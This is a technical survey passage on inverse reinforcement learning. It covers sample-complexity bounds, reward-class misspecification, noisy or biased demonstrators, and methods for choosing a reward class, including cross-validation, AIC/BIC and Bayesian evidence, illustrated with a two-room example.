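Random transitions can make a feature much more expensive. Imagine a demonstrator that chooses once between two actions. One leads to room B with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the only feature is whether the demonstrator ends up in B. Let λ be 1, and let the demonstrator be indifferent, so that it tosses a coin. Its choice moves the chance of reaching B by 0.1 in either direction, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of the feature. The total variance is 0.25, and nearly all of it is luck. The effective dimension is the ratio of the two, 25, so this one feature costs as much as 25 features would in a deterministic environment. (Schlaginhaufen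 and Kamgarpour define the effective dimension with an additional factor λ, which makes no difference here.)

The feature requires many demonstrations because the method uses only the demonstrator's feature totals. These show how often the demonstrator ended up in B but not which action it took, although the action is more informative. Maximum likelihood uses the actions directly, and its effective dimension in this example is 1. But with random transitions, its loss is not always convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two steps in which the loss is higher midway between two settings of the weights than at either setting, so a search that only goes downhill can stop before reaching the lowest loss. It is an open question, even for small environments, whether any algorithm can combine the smaller data requirement with tractable computation.

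### Bounds on lost reward

Two policies can differ in ways that don't matter to the demonstrator, so some older results bound the reward that the learned policy loses instead. Abbeel and Ng assume that the features lie between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. They prove that the learned policy loses at most ε compared with the demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

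n ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2d/δ).

This comes to about 400,000 trajectories for 64 features, γ = 0.99, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a loss of at most 5, when the largest possible value is 100. That many are enough, but may be far more than necessary.

How fast the required number of demonstrations grows with the number of features, d, depends on how the method limits the reward weights. With n demonstrations, the average total of each feature has a sampling error of order 1/√n. The loss under a given reward depends on the weighted sum of these errors, so the worst case comes from the allowed weights that make this sum largest.

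- If the squares of the weights sum to at most 1, the sum can reach about √(d/n), and the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d.
- If the absolute values sum to at most 1, the sum can't exceed the largest single error, which is about √(log d/n), and the number needed grows as log d.
- If every weight may be as large as 1 whatever the others are, the sum can reach about d/√n, and the number needed grows as d².

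Abbeel and Ng assume a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the reward weights, but their algorithm enforces only the looser limit on the sum of squares, so their bound grows faster. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, search only among non-negative weights that sum to 1. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, report that this method needs on the order of log d demonstrations, where d is the number of features, compared with d log d for Abbeel and Ng's. Going from 10 features to 1,000 would multiply the first requirement by 3 and the second by 300.

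Adding features can still require many more trajectories under the tighter limit. Take a reward of 0.5 in one block of 16 by 16 cells. With one feature per block, it needs a single weight of 0.5. With one feature per cell, it needs 256 weights of 0.5, which add up to 128, so a class with a limit of 1 no longer contains it. To include it again, the designer has to raise the limit, and the number of trajectories grows with the square of the limit. The designer can rely on logarithmic growth in the number of features only if they believe that a few of the many features carry most of the reward.

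The divergence can be small only if some reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, whereas the lost reward can be small for any behaviour, provided the class contains the demonstrator's true reward. When it does, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by a multiple of the error in the average feature totals, plus λ times the largest possible difference in entropy between policies. If the demonstrator has habits that no soft-optimal policy shares, the divergence might therefore stay large however much data there is, even though the learner collects nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

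Halving the estimation part of the divergence takes twice as many trajectories, while halving the bound on lost reward takes four times as many. These results are consistent because a small divergence x permits a loss of order √x.

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) assume the demonstrator's optimal action is known in every state and use samples only to estimate the transition probabilities. Their class contains every reward that depends on the state alone, so d equals |S|. They prove that a number of samples of order |S|² log(|S||A|), divided by the square of a margin, is enough to learn a reward that makes the known policy optimal in the true environment. The margin is the amount by which the demonstrator's action beats every alternative in every state, under some reward whose absolute values sum to 1. If no reward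 gives a positive margin, no finite number of samples guarantees success.

The constants in the sample formula are large. For 10 states that the agent can reach with equal probability, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 430 billion samples. In the proof, the square of |S| comes from errors in the transition probabilities building up over many steps, so a designer with an accurate simulator would avoid it, however rich the reward class. The guarantee covers only optimality, not closeness to the demonstrator's reward.

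### Why a small distance under a poor class can mislead

Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy to collect about as much reward as the demonstrator under every reward in the class. It alternates between finding the reward under which the policy and the demonstrator differ most and adjusting the policy to reduce that difference. The largest difference over the class serves as a distance between policies, so the class determines how many demonstrations the method needs and which differences it can detect.

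Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a bound for general reward classes, including neural networks, where there is no list of features to count. They measure the size of a class by its covering number, the smallest number of rewards needed so that every reward in the class is close to one of them. If 10 values cover the range of one weight, 10^d combinations cover d weights, so the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to d. In their bound, the estimation error is on the order of the square root of the ratio of this logarithm to the number of recorded steps. Because neighbouring steps in a trajectory resemble each other, they count as fewer independent samples in the bound.

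For a weighted sum of q fixed features, the logarithm is roughly q. For a neural network with D layers of width w, it is roughly w²D, which is usually far larger. Chen and colleagues compared the two classes on three simulated control tasks, with 500 demonstrations for each. Their network had three layers of up to 1,024 units, so w²D is about 3 million. For the smaller class, they froze the first two layers at random values and trained only the last, leaving 512 weights to train. Going by the bound, the full network should need thousands of times as much data. In the experiment, it did slightly better than the smaller class, although its training was less stable and took longer.

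Xu and colleagues likewise found that removing layers from the critic, which should reduce the estimation error in their own bound, made no significant difference to performance. A moderate penalty on how steeply the critic's reward changes did help. The number of parameters in a network is evidently a poor guide to how many demonstrations it needs, and these bounds are more useful for showing whether an error grows or shrinks than for predicting its size.

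The same bounds can make a small class look good only because it cannot distinguish between policies. Xu and colleagues point out that a class containing only constant rewards gives a distance of zero between any two policies. The estimation error is also zero, yet the learned policy can be far worse than the demonstrator's. Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion for any class of low complexity. A distance near zero means that the policies are nearly the same if the class contains every reward that changes gradually from one situation to the next, but they may be quite different if the class is a small network or a short list of features. Chen and colleagues describe the choice of class as a trade-off between generalization, which favours a small class, and representation, which favours a large one.

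The problem arises in the two rooms if the class has only the feature "in B". Suppose the demonstrator starts in either room with equal probability, loses 1 unit of reward whenever it crosses, and therefore never crosses. On average, it spends half its time in B. A learner with a weight of zero on "in B" chooses its room by coin toss at every step, so it also spends half its time in B. The two collect the same amount under every reward in the class, so the distance is zero and the fit looks perfect. But the learner crosses at half of its steps, and with γ = 0.9 it loses 5 units of the demonstrator's true reward. More recordings would only confirm that the demonstrator spends half its time in B.

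Xu and colleagues put both sides of the trade-off into one bound. They write the true reward as a weighted sum of rewards in the class, plus a constant, and define the compatible coefficient as the smallest total of absolute weights that achieves this. The lost reward is then at most

compatible coefficient × 1/(1 − γ) × (estimation error + other errors),

where the other errors come from a policy class that can't match the recordings and from imperfect optimisation. Enlarging the reward class raises the estimation error but can lower the coefficient. If the true reward is three times the largest reward that a one-feature class allows, the coefficient is 3, and a class with larger weights would bring it down. In the two rooms there is no way to write a dislike of crossing as a multiple of "in B" plus a constant, so the bound doesn't apply at all.

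The factor 1/(1 − γ) is one reason to use a reward class, despite its drawbacks, instead of cloning the policy. A cloned policy that makes a small error can drift into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger ones. Xu and colleagues show that the cloned policy's loss can grow as 1/(1 − γ)² in the worst case, which for γ = 0.99 is a factor of 10,000 instead of 100. They don't conclude that adversarial imitation is better overall, because with many demonstrations the cloning error can be so small that the larger factor hardly matters. The bound with the smaller factor holds only if the reward class can express the true reward.

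The Kullback–Leibler divergence would have detected the problem with the coin-tossing learner, because it compares the two policies directly and does not depend on which rewards the class contains. The demonstrator stays with probability 1 and the learner with probability 1/2, so each decision adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence. A designer who checks only whether the feature totals match would see a perfect fit. Computing the probability the learned policy assigns to the recorded actions would show that it predicts them no better than a coin toss.

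## Telling a class that is too small from a noisy or biased demonstrator

A reward class that leaves out something the demonstrator cares about will usually predict some actions badly, but so will an adequate class if the demonstrator is careless. A class that is too small needs more features, while a careless demonstrator calls for more recordings or a better model of human error.

### What misfit looks like

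Suppose a demonstrator in the two rooms has a reward with a weight of 1 on being in B, −0.5 on crossing and 0.5 on staying in A, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 as before. The table compares its behaviour with the best fit from a class that has only the feature "in B", and from a class that also has "crossing".

| | Demonstrator | "In B" only | "In B" and "crossing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses when in A | 47% | 70% | 47% |
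| Crosses when in B | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of time in B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Log loss per decision | 0.561 | 0.613 | 0.561 |

The log loss is the average negative log probability that a policy assigns to the demonstrator's actions, so lower is better.

The one-feature class again matches the feature average but not the behaviour. Because its rewards depend only on the state, it must predict the same chance of ending up in B from either room, so it predicts too much crossing. Its log loss stays at 0.613 however many decisions the observer records, while a table of action frequencies (a simple form of behavioural cloning) approaches 0.561. With 100 decisions, a standard likelihood-ratio test would reject the one-feature class about nine times in ten.

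The cloned policy is needed for comparison because most of the 0.613 comes from the demonstrator's own randomness, which no reward class could predict. Only the gap of 0.052 comes from the class. In a large environment, most states appear in the recordings once or never, so the cloned policy needs a lot of data before the comparison means much.

### A perfect fit by the wrong class

The two-feature class fits perfectly, with weights of 0.47 on being in B and −0.75 on crossing. These weights differ from the true weights by 0.28 times the unidentified direction of the three-feature class. Someone who interprets them as the demonstrator's preferences would conclude that it cares about being in B half as much as it does.

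In fact, the two-feature class can fit any soft-optimal demonstrator in the two rooms, whatever its reward. One can see this in advance from the matrix used in the rank test. The number of independent restrictions that a class places on behaviour is

|S||A| − rank[Φ, M].

This difference is 4 − 4 = 0 for the two-feature class, so a good fit is no evidence that the class is right. It is 1 for the one-feature class, where the single constraint is that both rooms lead to B with equal probability. It is more than 49,000 for 64 block features on a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, so there are many ways to detect a misfit.

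A second task can reveal an error that is not visible in the first. With the door open, the two-feature class gave crossing a weight of −0.75. Locked into room B, the demonstrator tries the door 38 per cent of the time, which the class can explain only with a weight of −0.5. Locked into room A, it tries the door 27 per cent of the time, and the weight has to be −1. Such a large change between tasks suggests that the weight is compensating for a missing feature, although a change in the demonstrator's preferences would produce the same pattern.

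### Estimating whether any reward explains the human

A robot that learns from people in a home may get only a few demonstrations. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, therefore built a measure of misfit into the learning itself. Their model gives a trajectory x the probability

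P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) lists the trajectory's feature totals and the weights θ are costs. The number β plays the part of 1/λ, so a low β means a noisy human. Designers usually fix it, but Bobu and colleagues hold the length of θ at 1 and estimate β together with the weights.

If the human is pursuing something outside the class, the demonstration looks far from optimal under every θ, and only low values of β can explain it. At β = 0, every θ gives the demonstration the same probability, so the robot's belief about the weights doesn't change. A designer can have the robot stop and ask for clarification if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. The computation was coarse, using 19 weight vectors, nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 1,500 sampled trajectories to normalise the probabilities.

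Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The reward class had three features, which were efficiency of motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When the experimenters asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The belief inferred from all 12 together still peaked at those weights, but at a β of about 1, compared with 100 for the best single demonstration, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, the belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

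The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with one in the class. From a different starting position, some people who were keeping the robot away from their own bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Its confidence was low for others, who took a short path past the laptop. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence stayed low, though the result leaned slightly towards the laptop.

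The second set of experiments used corrections, in which a person pushes the arm as it moves. The robot compares each push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between their squared magnitudes. For example, if height is the known feature, someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient, while someone who wants it upright changes its height only by accident, with a larger push than that change needed. Twelve more people supplied single corrections, and β was significantly higher when the class contained the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). The pushes that the class could not explain still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

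A user study with 12 participants tested a robot that learns less from pushes with a low β. If the class lacked the relevant feature, it ended up closer to the desired feature values than a robot with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less along the way (p = 0.0025). If the class contained the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants reported less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That is to be expected, since ignoring a correction prevents unintended learning but doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright. To interpret β, the experimenters first needed pushes for which they knew whether the class contained the feature.

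### A missing feature or a careless human

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β could mean either that the class lacks a feature or that the model of the human is wrong. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) always treats a low β as a sign of a missing feature and has the robot start learning a new one, which wastes the user's time if the user was just clumsy.

Repeated demonstrations can help distinguish noise from a missing feature, because careless mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, whereas a missing feature pushes every attempt in the same direction. In one cup experiment, people trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, although the feature rewarded dropping it to table height at once. A single demonstration left the weights unclear, but 12 together identified the right one and raised confidence. In the experiment where people protected their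 own bodies, using 12 demonstrations lowered confidence, moving even more of the belief to the lowest values of β.

One can also measure how careless a person is on a task whose objective is known. If the same person then seems much less rational on a new task of similar difficulty, a missing feature is a more likely cause than carelessness. Varied tasks become more important as the class grows. Bobu and colleagues warn that for almost any single demonstration, an expressive class contains some reward that fits it, so only a diverse set of demonstrations can show that no reward in the class fits them all.

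The recordings may also be incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clinicians may act on observations that are never recorded, which makes good decisions look poor. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, adding features computed from the existing records may be the wrong fix.

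### When a richer class absorbs human error

Random mistakes do limited harm because they mostly lower β. Systematic errors are worse because a rich reward class can fit them as if they were preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls a wrong decision model behavioural misspecification and a function class that is too small statistical misspecification. Enlarging the class can therefore hide behavioural misspecification while appearing to fix statistical misspecification.

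Suppose a person likes room B with a weight of 1.22 and doesn't mind crossing, so that they would normally end up in B three times out of four. In room A, they are distracted half the time and stay put without thinking, so they cross from A only 37.5 per cent of the time. A class with one feature, "in B", can't fit this behaviour, and the misfit is a useful warning. Adding a second feature for crossing gives a perfect fit, with a weight of 0.21 on being in B and −0.80 on crossing, but it wrongly represents the distraction as a dislike of crossing. By these weights, moving from A to B for good is worth about 1.1, when its true worth to the person is 11.

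Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer cannot determine the reward, because any reward fits the observed policy if the planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help.

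One might hope that simplicity would favour the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes them, and consider three absurd pairs:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
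- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A short program can construct each of these absurd pairs from the policy. Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, which is a theorem for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short. The sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine, but this is a conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour and the complexity almost unchanged, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a competent person who likes room B from a perverse one who hates it.

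The choice of reward class excludes some of these explanations. Most small classes don't contain the reward that gives 1 to whatever the person does, though a class with a feature for every state-action pair does. But every linear class that contains a reward also contains its negative, so only an assumption about the planner can exclude the perverse person, who minimizes their own reward.

### How modest the assumptions can be

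Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and reward will be enough to infer the rest from data. They note that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often reach similar conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong an assumption about the planner can be before the learned reward is wrong too. Their strict standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the environment as the true reward does, and their looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

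The assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal is not robust to any error under either standard. The assumption that it is soft-optimal meets the strict standard when the assumed noise level λ is wrong, but not under any other error. Villin and colleagues explain that an error in λ is harmless here because it only rescales the reward.

Boltzmann rationality, a close relative of the soft-optimal model, meets the looser standard under much weaker conditions. It makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value, assuming optimal play afterwards. The reward learned with this model has the right optimal policies for any demonstrator that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's hope, since the condition doesn't depend on why the person makes mistakes. But the distracted person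 doesn't satisfy it, because in room A they stay 62.5 per cent of the time when crossing is better. If they were distracted only one time in five, they would cross 60 per cent of the time and satisfy it.

None of these models can guarantee even the looser standard if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the two standards with a distance between rewards, which ranges from 0 for rewards that rank policies identically to 1 for a reward and its opposite. In their longer paper of the same year, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the learned reward about 0.5 from the true one, and that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can put it almost 1 away.

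These are worst cases, and a smaller class can avoid some of them. Skalse and Abate show that every guarantee for the full set of rewards also holds for any subset on which the assumed and actual models differ, but an impossibility result may not. For example, the proof about the discount factor no longer applies if only one transition can carry a reward. In the two rooms, suppose the demonstrator ends up in B three times out of four and the observer assumes γ = 0.5. The observer infers a weight of 2.2 on being in B, where the true weight is 1.22, and still infers 0 on crossing, so the ranking of policies is correct. But Skalse and Abate stress that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, which is in doubt when the class may be too small.

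Fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't prevent the reversal, because a reward of fixed size can consist almost entirely of shaping, and the tiny remainder that determines behaviour may have either sign. A linear class that passes the rank test contains no pure shaping rewards, so if the length of its weight vector is fixed, a small enough change in the policy can change the reward only slightly. The policy change may have to be very small if some features are nearly indistinguishable.

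Experiments with more realistic planners have had mixed results. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) reduced the error in the inferred reward by making the model of the human more accurate, and that Shah and colleagues (2019) had significant practical difficulties learning the planner from data. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more flexible reward could make up for a wrong planner. They simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice, and recorded 100 drives through a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and icy patches. They fitted three increasingly flexible versions of inverse reinforcement learning to these drives. The most flexible version adjusted the noise level, the rate of random actions, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between cones.

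Even this version fitted poorly. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted policy mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The misfit was visible because the reward class was too small to fit the driver's biased behavior. With a separate reward for every state and action, the fit could have matched the driver's average choice in each state, and the driver's failure to notice ice would have looked like a preference for driving on it.

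When Banerjee and colleagues modelled attention explicitly, they recovered biases about ice and cones well from simulated drives, and biases about parked cars less well. In a driving simulator with scenes from real roads, 80 simulated trajectories, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to estimate three attentional biases. In all these tests, the observer knew the driver's true reward, except for the bonus in the comparison. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attentional biases together to future work.

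## Selecting the size of the class from data

A designer who doesn't know the approximation errors has to use the demonstrations to choose a reward class. The methods below fit each candidate class to the demonstrations, then correct for the better fit a larger class gets even when its extra features are useless.

### Structural risk minimisation

*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) adapts a standard method from statistical learning theory, which adds a penalty for the size of a class to a measure of how poorly it fits. The designer starts with a list of candidate classes, preferably nested, so that each contains the one before. They could be polynomials of rising degree in the state and action, or smooth functions built from Gaussian kernels, with the limit on the functions' size loosened from one class to the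 next.

The measure of misfit doesn't require solving for the best policy under each candidate reward. It assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known family with adjustable parameters, which one estimates from the recordings by maximum likelihood. If the policy is optimal for some reward, no small change in the parameters can increase the reward it collects, so the gradient of the expected reward is zero. A single trajectory gives an estimate of this gradient:

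g = Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) × (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …)

Here ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the change in parameters that would make the recorded action more probable, and the bracket is the discounted reward that followed it. The empirical risk of a reward is the average size of g over the n recorded trajectories. Shrinking the reward would shrink g, so Qu and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to 1.

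The penalty comes from the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the class can fit noise. Each of n recorded situations is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and each reward in the class is scored by the average of label times reward. The complexity is the expected value of the highest score over all coin tosses. It is 0 for a class with only one reward, because the labels average out, and 1 for a class that can give every situation any value between −1 and 1, because some reward in it matches whatever labels the coin gives.

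For a linear class with weights that sum to 1, Qu and colleagues bound the complexity at each time step by

(Φ₁ + … + Φ_d) / √n,

where Φ_p is the largest size of feature p at that step in the recordings. They add up these bounds over the time steps, discounting later ones and multiplying by how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to its parameters. Each candidate class then gets a score, which is the lowest empirical risk of any reward in the class plus twice the penalty. The method picks the class with the lowest score, and that class's best reward is the learned reward.

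With high probability, the true risk of this reward exceeds the minimum of (risk + 4 × penalty) over all rewards in the candidate classes by at most a remainder that shrinks as 1/√n. The remainder grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of classes. For a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability, going from 5 candidate classes to 500 raises the remainder by about 31 per cent, so a long list of candidates reduces accuracy only slightly.

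Qu and colleagues tested the method on linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action and the reward is minus a quadratic function of both. The five candidate classes were:

1. linear terms in the state and action
2. these plus quadratic terms in the state
3. these plus quadratic terms in the action
4. these plus cubic terms in the state
5. these plus cubic terms in the action.

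The true reward was in the third class. With 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps each, the empirical risk, averaged over 50 trials, fell until the third class and then hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising. The method usually chose the third class and rarely the first or second.

More data shift the choice towards larger classes, because the penalty shrinks as 1/√n while the empirical risk approaches the true risk of the best reward in the class. If moving to a larger class lowers the risk by Δ and raises the penalty by c/√n, the method selects the larger class once n exceeds (c/Δ)². An improvement half as large therefore needs four times as many trajectories, whereas under the d/(2n) rate for imitation it would need only twice as many. Qu and colleagues derive this shift from the formula but did not test it, since their selection experiment used a single sample size.

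The main limitation of the test is that the true class was among the candidates. In a real application, the reward may lie outside all of the classes, and the risk may then keep falling slowly from one class to the next, with no clear point at which to stop. The policy family was also known in the test. If it is wrong, the gradient at the fitted parameters need not be zero even under the true reward, and the method may select a larger reward class to compensate.

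The penalty depends on the units of the features, so designers should first bring the features to a common scale. It also penalizes large classes too heavily. When non-negative weights sum to 1, the Rademacher complexity grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, but the bound adds up all the feature sizes as if every weight could be 1 at once.

### Held-out likelihood

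A more common approach is to fit each class to part of the demonstrations and see how well it predicts the rest. The score is the average log loss on m held-out decisions,

−(1/m) Σ log π̂(a|s),

where π̂ is the soft-optimal policy for the fitted reward. On new trajectories, the expected value of this score is the demonstrator's own randomness plus the divergence between the demonstrator and the learner. The first part is the same for every class, so differences in score estimate differences in the sum of approximation and estimation error. No formula for the penalty is needed, and the class doesn't have to contain the true reward.

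The estimate can be noisy. In the two rooms, when the demonstrator also cared about staying in A, the class with only "in B" had a log loss 0.052 higher than the class with both "in B" and "crossing". The per-decision difference in loss has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so it takes roughly 150 held-out decisions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by dividing the demonstrations into, say, five parts, holding out each part in turn, and averaging the five scores.

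How the demonstrations are divided matters more than the number of parts. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise first deciding what will be new when the model is used, then holding out whole units of that kind. For example, whole trajectories are held out if the learned reward has to predict new journeys by the same drivers, and all the trajectories of some drivers are held out if it has to predict new drivers.

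Holding out individual time steps is nearly always a mistake. If a driver's two-second lane change is recorded ten times a second and every fifth time step is in the test set, the neighbours of each test step are in the training set. A class with a feature for each short stretch of road can then score well by memorising where that driver steered. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent units if the aim is to predict new people. Repeating the split many times makes the score more stable but doesn't correct it.

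*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) warns that holding out whole groups can bias the estimate when the groups differ greatly in size. One way to check whether this matters is to compute two averages, one that weights every decision equally and one that weights every group equally. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) does this in a comparison of three inverse reinforcement learning methods on Arctic shipping routes, where the groups are vessels. The three methods ranked in the same order under both averages, and also on a test set from a different period than the training data.

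The best score among many candidates is too optimistic an estimate of future performance, because the winner's lead is partly luck. Reported performance has to come from separate demonstrations that played no part in the choice. Feature screening, including automatic screening such as the F-statistic ranking in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also has to use only the training part of each split, because features chosen with the help of the test data will seem to predict that data.

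When several classes score about equally well, it is common to use the one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest class whose score is within one standard error of the best. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) uses this rule to set the smoothness of a model of how opinions spread, keeping all of each individual's data in the same fold. For reward classes, the rule makes sense if the aim is imitation and demonstrations are scarce. It is riskier if the reward will be used in other environments, because a feature that barely improves prediction in one environment may matter a lot in another.

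### The criteria of Akaike and Schwarz

Information criteria replace the held-out data with a formula, so the fit can use every demonstration. Let L be the highest likelihood that any reward in the class gives to the data, and k the number of fitted weights. Akaike's criterion is

AIC = −2 log L + 2k,

and the class with the lowest value wins. Like held-out likelihood, it estimates how well the class will predict new data. A fitted reward gives its own training data a log-likelihood about k/2 higher than the best reward in the class does. On new data of the same size, its log-likelihood is about k/2 lower than that of the best reward, which is the d/(2n) rate multiplied by n. Training data therefore flatter the fitted reward by k in total, and the formula doubles this because it starts from −2 log L.

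This reasoning holds only if there are many more demonstrations than weights, the class can reproduce the behaviour at least approximately, and the weights maximise the likelihood. When transitions are random, methods that match feature totals don't maximise the likelihood, and their estimation error may be far larger than k/2.

Schwarz's criterion, usually called the Bayesian information criterion, is

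BIC = −2 log L + k log N,

where N is the number of data points. It charges more per weight than Akaike's as soon as N is 8 or more. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, explain the difference in purpose. Akaike's criterion aims at good prediction. Schwarz's approximates the probability of the data under the class as a whole, and if some candidate class is true, the probability of choosing the smallest true one tends to 1 as the data grow.

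Suppose a feature has an identifiable weight but no effect on the demonstrator. Akaike's criterion can be expected to add it about 16 per cent of the time, however much data there is. With 1,000 decisions, Schwarz's criterion can be expected to add it about 0.9 per cent of the time. Because Schwarz's criterion is stricter, it needs more data to accept a feature that has a small but real effect.

It isn't always clear what to count as N. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. They modelled each player as switching between intentions, each with its own reward, and used the likelihood of test data and Schwarz's criterion to choose two intentions. The criterion's penalty per parameter would be 10.8 if N is the number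 of decisions and 8.0 if it is the number of people. Decisions are the right unit if everyone shares the same parameters and each choice depends only on the current state, but if people differ in lasting ways, the data contain less information than the number of decisions suggests.

### Bayesian evidence

A Bayesian analysis gives each class a prior distribution p(θ) over its weights. The evidence for the class is the probability of the data averaged over that prior:

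p(data | class) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The Bayes factor, the ratio of two classes' evidence, is the factor by which the data change the odds between them. A larger class spreads its prior over more rewards, most of which predict the data badly, so its evidence rises only if the fit improves enough to outweigh this dilution. For large N, Schwarz's criterion approximates −2 times the log evidence, dropping the prior and keeping only the rate at which the data narrow down each weight.

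*Bayes in the sky* (2008), a review of Bayesian methods in cosmology, gives a formula for the case of one extra weight. If the estimate lies z standard errors from zero, the standard error is s, and the prior is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation S, then the Bayes factor in favour of leaving the weight out is

√(1 + S²/s²) × exp(−z² / (2(1 + s²/S²))).

For the coin-tossing demonstrator in the two rooms, 1,000 decisions determine the weight on crossing with a standard error of 0.063. If chance produces an estimate of 0.19, three standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor favours including the crossing feature by 5.6 to 1 with S = 1, but favours leaving it out by 1.8 to 1 with S = 10. The choice of prior alone reverses the conclusion, although either prior could be considered vague.

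The review recommends basing the prior on what is plausible before seeing the data, and checking whether the result survives other reasonable choices. That is harder for rewards than for physical constants, because a reward weight has no natural unit except the demonstrator's noise level λ. Computing the evidence is also slow. The review estimates that one widely used algorithm needs around 100,000 likelihood evaluations, and in inverse reinforcement learning each evaluation normally means solving for a soft-optimal policy.

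### Why none of these scores can detect shaping

Shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same likelihood on both training and held-out data. Any score that depends on the reward only through the likelihood is therefore the same for both.

Shaping also leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. From any step t onwards, the discounted total of a shaping reward is v(s_t) on average, whichever action the demonstrator takes. Its contribution to the expected gradient in a state s is therefore v(s) times the average of ∇log π(a|s), which is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1 for all parameter values. Qu and colleagues measure the size of the gradient separately for each trajectory, so shaping can still affect their empirical risk through sampling noise. This effect favours rewards whose gradient estimates vary less, but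 lower variance is not evidence that a reward is closer to the demonstrator's.

For evidence, the result takes one line of algebra. Choose coordinates for the weights so that α describes the identified directions and β the unidentified ones. The likelihood depends on α alone, so

p(data | class) = ∫∫ p(data | α) p(α, β) dβ dα = ∫ p(data | α) p(α) dα.

The unidentified part integrates to 1 and drops out. Adding an unidentified direction leaves the evidence unchanged as long as the prior on α stays the same. *Bayes in the sky* states the general rule that evidence does not penalise parameters which the data leave unconstrained, and *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses* (2021) calls the rule widely unappreciated. The criteria of Akaike and Schwarz do penalise such parameters if k counts all the weights, which is a mistake for a reward class. In a linear class,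 k should be the number of identified directions,

k = rank[Φ, M] − |S|,

which is d minus the number of unidentified directions from the rank test.

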